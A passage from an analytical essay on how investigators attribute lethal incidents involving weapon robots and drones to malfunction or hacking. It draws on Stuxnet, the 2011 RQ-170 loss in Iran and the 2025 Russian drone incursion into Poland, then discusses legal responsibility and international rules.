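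Considering motive also encourages investigators to find the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan illustrate this with an imagined inquiry into the real 2012 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil company. If Saudi investigators found that local Shia activists had carried out the attack, they might assume that Iran had ordered it, even without evidence of a connection.

A radio attack on a weapon robot can be easier to attribute than an intrusion because the signal comes from a physical location. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction of the signal, and the lines cross near the transmitter. If they cross inside a foreign barracks, investigators hardly need to identify the individual operator to attribute the attack to that state. A transmitter in an abandoned van would be much weaker evidence against any state, and altered code from a supplier has no transmitter to locate.

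### Planted clues and disguised attacks

Attackers can fake technical clues, for example by setting a server to Shanghai office hours or putting Spanish words into a program. When hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, both the technical clues and the political motive pointed to North Korea. The FBI could attribute the attack to Russia with high confidence because it also had intelligence, according to E-International Relations.

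An attacker can fake a language setting with almost no effort, so the setting is weak evidence by itself. Faking a private conversation between two commanders is harder, because the attacker would have to know that somebody was listening and on which line.

An attacker can also disguise the whole attack as a fault. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It occasionally changed their operating conditions, for example by making them spin too fast or too slowly, and could meanwhile show the control room normal readings. Centrifuges break down anyway, so these failures looked familiar to the staff. The sabotage became public only after Stuxnet spread to computers elsewhere. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

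A similar program in the sentry vehicle could turn the launcher while logging that the launcher had not moved. Investigators who relied on the log would not notice. A separate camera, or a sensor with its own recorder, might reveal the movement.

Both governments may have reasons to call such an event a fault, and both may have reasons to call it an attack:

| Government | Reasons to say "malfunction" | Reasons to say "attack" |
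|---|---|---|
| Owner of the robot | Hide a vulnerability from other enemies, avoid pressure to retaliate | Protect its commanders and suppliers from blame, win support from allies |
| Suspected attacker | Avoid retaliation, keep using the method | Gain prestige, make the enemy distrust its weapons |

### The American drone in Iran

Iran and the United States gave opposite explanations for the loss of an RQ-170 Sentinel in December 2011. The unarmed stealth drone, which the CIA was using for surveillance, came down near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran. Iran's armed forces first claimed to have shot it down (Cobb, 2011, *Iran Shoots Down U.S. Drone Amid Evidence of Growing Western Covert Programs*). Iran later said that its electronic warfare specialists had taken it over, and state television showed it almost intact.

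The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gives the most detailed version of this claim. The anonymous engineer said that his colleagues had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then sent false GPS signals so that it would land in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site was a few metres higher or lower than the real base.

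American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous" (Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*). But they did not explain how the drone had reached the ground intact.

Independent experts mostly doubted the takeover. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'*, Iran would have had to find a stealth drone, jam its encrypted GPS signal at high altitude, and replace that signal with one the drone accepted. Dennis Gormley, an expert on uncrewed aircraft, thought that Iran's air defences couldn't even have detected the drone. An aviation website replied that a jamming system recently supplied by Russia might have picked up the drone's own transmissions. American engineers also pointed out that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by motion sensors, so false GPS signals alone might not have been enough.

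John Pescatore, an analyst who had worked for the National Security Agency, called the takeover possible but not plausible in TechCentral.ie's *Spy drone GPS spoofing claims doubted by security analysts* (2011). He thought it more likely that the drone's control system had failed by itself, or that jamming had cut the link and the fail-safe then hadn't worked. In the second case, both governments would be partly right, since Iran would have jammed the link and the drone's fail-safe would have been faulty.

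Iran argued that a drone that had failed would have hit the ground harder. Several experts replied that banners hid the landing gear on television, as one might expect if a rough landing had damaged it. But the engineer's story also includes a rough landing, so a damaged underside fits both accounts.

The engineer's reliability is also uncertain. Harry Raduege, a retired American general, took the claim for boasting, arguing that a country with such a capability would keep it secret. But the engineer did not know at first that the Monitor would publish what he said, which makes a staged boast less likely. He may still have been repeating what people around him wanted to believe.

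Independent analysts could confirm that Iran had a real RQ-170, but not that Iran had captured it by spoofing. Spoofing a drone was possible in principle, as the Texas team demonstrated six months later on a much easier target. Iran had the drone's memory and the United States had the control station's records, and neither published enough for outsiders to reconstruct the flight. Iran later released video that it said came from the drone and built similar aircraft, but this mostly proves that it had the drone. A control failure, perhaps with some help from jamming, still seems more likely than a complete takeover.

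### Russian drones over Poland

In the Polish case, nobody seriously disputes whose drones they were. The argument is about whether Russia meant to send them there.

Russian drones crossed into Poland between about 11:30 p.m. on 9 September 2025 and 6:30 the next morning, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) gives the first Polish count of 19 airspace violations. Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, gives 21, the number Prime Minister Donald Tusk later announced. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 30 drones in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem* (2026). The early figures cover violations the authorities detected, whereas the prosecutors counted what people found on the ground. Radar operators apparently missed some drones or mistook several for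 one.

Most of the drones were Gerberas, a cheap type that Russia can use as a decoy or fit with explosives. NATO aircraft shot down three or four, and nobody died.

Poland's case for intent rested largely on the number of drones. Foreign minister Radosław Sikorski said that one or two might have been a technical malfunction, but that it "defies imagination" that 19 crossed by accident. He and his Lithuanian and Ukrainian counterparts called the flights a deliberate and coordinated strike. A senior Ukrainian official said he had never seen such large deviations in more than three years of war.

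The number of stray drones is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar drones that fly through the same jamming do not fail independently. If the jamming defeats one cheap receiver, it may well defeat 20. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones and each has a 1 percent chance of straying. Four would stray on average. The chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million if the drones failed independently, but it could be much higher if the same jamming affected many of them.

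Thomas Withington, an expert in electronic warfare, made a better argument. A drone that loses its satellite signal can continue on its motion sensors, and he thought that such a drone could have got deep into Poland only if Russia had programmed it to go there. One came down about 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. But a drone with a false position might also fly that far while looking for a target in Ukraine. Some of the drones had run out of fuel, which is to be expected both if they were lost and if Russia had sent them one way to test Poland's defences.

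Russia denied planning to hit targets in Poland and implied that its drones couldn't reach that far, but the wreckage showed that they could. Belarus's chief of the general staff blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine, and said that his forces had shot down some stray drones and shared information with Poland. Poland confirmed receiving a warning.

Russian propaganda channels went further and claimed that Ukraine had jammed the drones or taken control of them. *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, treats both claims as disinformation. No public evidence supports a Ukrainian takeover, but the jamming claim is more plausible because Ukrainian officials acknowledged that they jam during Russian attacks and that this can push drones off course. PISM also reports that accounts known for Russian disinformation had predicted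 a Ukrainian "provocation" before the flights. That timing is less suspicious if the accounts constantly make such predictions.

Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand reported for CNN in *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland* that Western intelligence officials disagreed. One senior official said the flight pattern looked like that of drones that were lost and trying to regain a GPS signal. The official leaned towards an accident, partly because of the Belarusian warning. Another US military official and a congressional official thought the flights were intentional. A senior US military official in the region put the odds at "50-50".

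Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, raised the possibility that the operation was "intentional to make it look unintentional". This suspicion is reasonable, but most of the evidence is useless for testing it, because unarmed decoys, cheap receivers and confused flight paths would be equally likely after an accident or a good imitation of one. To tell them apart, investigators would need something from the planning stage, such as the route stored in a drone's memory or an intercepted order.

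NATO announced a new air defence mission along its eastern flank without waiting to find out whether Russia had sent the drones deliberately. The mission made sense either way, because drones that stray by accident can also kill people. Retaliating against Russia would have required much more certainty about its intentions.

Polish military counterintelligence, prosecutors and NATO partners examined the drones' wreckage, flight paths and crash sites, according to Militarnyi's *Poland Investigates Russian Drones Crashed in September* (2025). They traced the launches to mobile platforms in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied Ukraine. Only a few had passed over Belarus, contrary to early reports that most had come from there.

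Some drones carried SIM cards from Polish mobile operators. Niezalezna.pl's *Ponad 30 rosyjskich dronów wleciało do Polski. Szokujące ustalenia śledczych* (2026) reports that how Russia obtained them is secret. The cards suggest somebody expected the drones to come within reach of Polish networks. But Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks, so they don't prove Poland was the destination.

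In October 2026 Rzeczpospolita reported that the prosecutors had closed the case because they could not establish who had personally ordered and directed the flights. They had no doubt that the drones were Russian, but a criminal case needs a defendant. Their finding on intent is in the classified part of the file. The newspaper reported that investigators lean towards thinking Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. This makes intent somewhat more likely than the "50-50" officials gave a year earlier, but the account is unofficial and the reasons for the finding are not public.

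The same night, a house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof, and early reports blamed a Russian drone. Investigators found that the damage came from an American-made AIM-9X missile fired by a Dutch F-35 trying to protect the area. Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione* (2026) reports that prosecutors also closed this case, because the pilot had acted within his authority. They did not disclose whether the missile had missed or malfunctioned. The Polish news site Onet, citing its own sources, had reported a technical failure just after launch.

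### Who investigates

The Wyryki prosecutors only had to decide whether anybody had committed a crime, so they could close their case without telling the public why the missile hit a house. Armies that want to prevent another accident need an inquiry that explains the cause.

The American armed forces often run two investigations. A safety investigation looks for the cause and can promise witnesses confidentiality. Commanders may not use those statements to punish anyone, and courts generally can't obtain them. A technician who forgot to tighten a thermal imager's mount is more likely to admit it under these conditions. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for a public report, discipline or a lawsuit, but it can't use the confidential statements. The families of the dead may therefore never see the military's best explanation of what happened.

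This arrangement suits accidents better than attacks. American safety rules generally exclude damage from direct enemy action, so the choice of investigators can depend on whether the incident was an attack, which is the question they are supposed to answer. If officers suspect a hack early, counterintelligence may take over and classify the evidence. If they suspect a defect, a safety team may start work without anyone who knows how to look for an intruder.

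Each investigator also has an interest in the result. A military safety board wants to stop further deaths, but its members belong to the service that chose the weapon. Prosecutors need a person they can charge with a crime, so a fault spread across many small decisions is of little use to them. An intelligence service may prefer to keep a hack secret so it can watch the attacker or protect the source that identified them.

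The manufacturer is the hardest party to leave out of an investigation, since its engineers know the code best. But it may lose contracts if investigators find a software defect, and a finding that a mediocre hacker got in through a default password would be about as damaging. In the Lohatla case, the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure abroad. Investigators should use a manufacturer's engineers as witnesses and guides, but have someone else repeat the important tests.

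### What the finding changes

If a defect caused the sentry vehicle to fire, the army that operates it has to repair the whole fleet and deal with the families. The army is also responsible for what its weapons do to others. If the vehicle had killed villagers instead of soldiers, the question under the law of armed conflict would be whether the army had taken all feasible precautions to spare civilians. An honest and reasonable mistake is not necessarily a violation. Keeping the vehicle in service after learning of the defect would be much harder to defend.

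A commander's legal responsibility depends mostly on what he or she knew. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard law clinic, explains that a commander could be held directly criminally liable only if he or she intended to misuse the weapon. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, but a robot can't commit a crime because it has no intentions. Even without that obstacle, a commander might not understand the software well enough to foresee the error, or have time to stop it. Proof of a hack would usually help a commander's defence, unless he or she had ignored a warning about the vulnerability.

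US law strongly protects manufacturers from lawsuits. Human Rights Watch notes that victims generally can't sue a contractor that followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Contractors are also immune from civil claims over wartime acts. Even without these rules, a case would be difficult because a robot may kill the wrong people while working as designed. If investigators clearly find a defect, the manufacturer is therefore more likely to lose a contract than a court case.

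A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and intelligence services, and of private hackers who act on its instructions or under its control. Whether the hack was lawful depends largely on who died and whether the two countries were already at war. If they were, enemy soldiers would generally be lawful targets, so a hack that turned the launcher on the patrol could be a lawful attack. Deliberately turning it on villagers would be a war crime. In peacetime, killing the soldiers would normally be an illegal use of force, and the victim state might claim a right to defend itself.

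The hacker may not be the only one to blame for a hack. Suppose testers had warned the army a year earlier that anyone with a default password could redraw the vehicle's firing zone, and the army stationed it beside a village anyway. The intruder chose to kill people, but the army still had a duty to guard against an intrusion it could foresee, and it failed to do so.

In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The case shows that a state can be responsible for a danger it knew about even if the person who created it remains unknown. However, a hacked robot differs from a minefield, and no court appears to have ruled on a hacked weapon.

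How much blame the owner deserves depends on the flaw the attacker used. An army deserves little blame for a flaw that nobody knew about and that a skilled foreign service spent years finding, but much more for an old flaw on its repair list, like the 19 out of 20 that one American weapons programme had left unfixed. Investigators should establish how the attacker used the flaw, when the owner learned of it and what the owner then did.

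### Malfunction and hacking as excuses

According to *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro worries that states will be able to blame their systems "for malfunctioning instead of taking responsibility for their decisions". He says the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but a person the weapon wrongly targeted has no real legal recourse. He also expects commanders to feel less responsible as the systems become harder to predict. Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion, which is partly why it wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Hacking would be an even more convenient excuse than a malfunction, because the state could blame a foreign attacker.

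In theory, neither excuse is worth much. Human Rights Watch itself points out that states must investigate and prosecute gross violations of human rights, and that the law of armed conflict requires personal accountability for war crimes. A state that reports a malfunction also has to explain why it fielded the weapon and how it tested it. The malfunction excuse gets weaker each time it is used, because after the first death the army knows about the defect and can't say that nobody could have foreseen another.

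Learned models weaken this last argument. A model might mistake a patrol for the enemy in March and do the same with a group of farmers in June, and the army could describe these as two new and unrelated errors. Asaro would require commanders to demonstrate that they can fully control a weapon before they use it. If they can't, their decision to use it is already the mistake, whatever the model does later. This seems right, though full control may be impossible with any complex weapon.

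The larger problem is enforcement, because a state that blames a hack normally also holds the log and the wreckage and can classify both. Poland has independent newspapers, and its prosecutors opened a case, but the public still doesn't know why the missile hit the house in Wyryki. A government with more to hide could announce a hack and keep the evidence secret. Existing duties limit this excuse only if someone outside the chain of command can check it.

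A state that really was hacked can usually offer some proof without publishing its secrets. It could let outside engineers inspect the authentication records, or show allies the altered firing zone next to the approved one. If it refuses, or has kept no records for a weapon that could easily have kept them, outsiders have reason to give its explanation less weight. In the Albanian case, the court was willing to rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be.

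### International rules

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for years, but has said little about hacking. In 2019 the countries in these talks endorsed 11 non-binding principles. *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* (van de Pol, 2021) quotes one under which countries that develop or acquire new weapons of this kind should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists might get hold of the weapons.

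This principle only requires a country to consider hacking, not to act on it. It does not define adequate protection or require anyone to keep a log or investigate a death. Van de Pol, who wrote the work as a master's thesis at Leiden University, favours common security standards for weapons. These would also help after a lethal error, because investigators could compare the robot's protection with an agreed minimum instead of arguing about what its owner should have done.

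Firmer rules on autonomous weapons are now possible. Formal talks began in Geneva in 2014, and in November 2026 governments decided to start developing rules. The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty, so the result may be voluntary. Even a non-binding text could make excuses easier to check if it included a request for states to keep protected logs and let outsiders examine them after a death.
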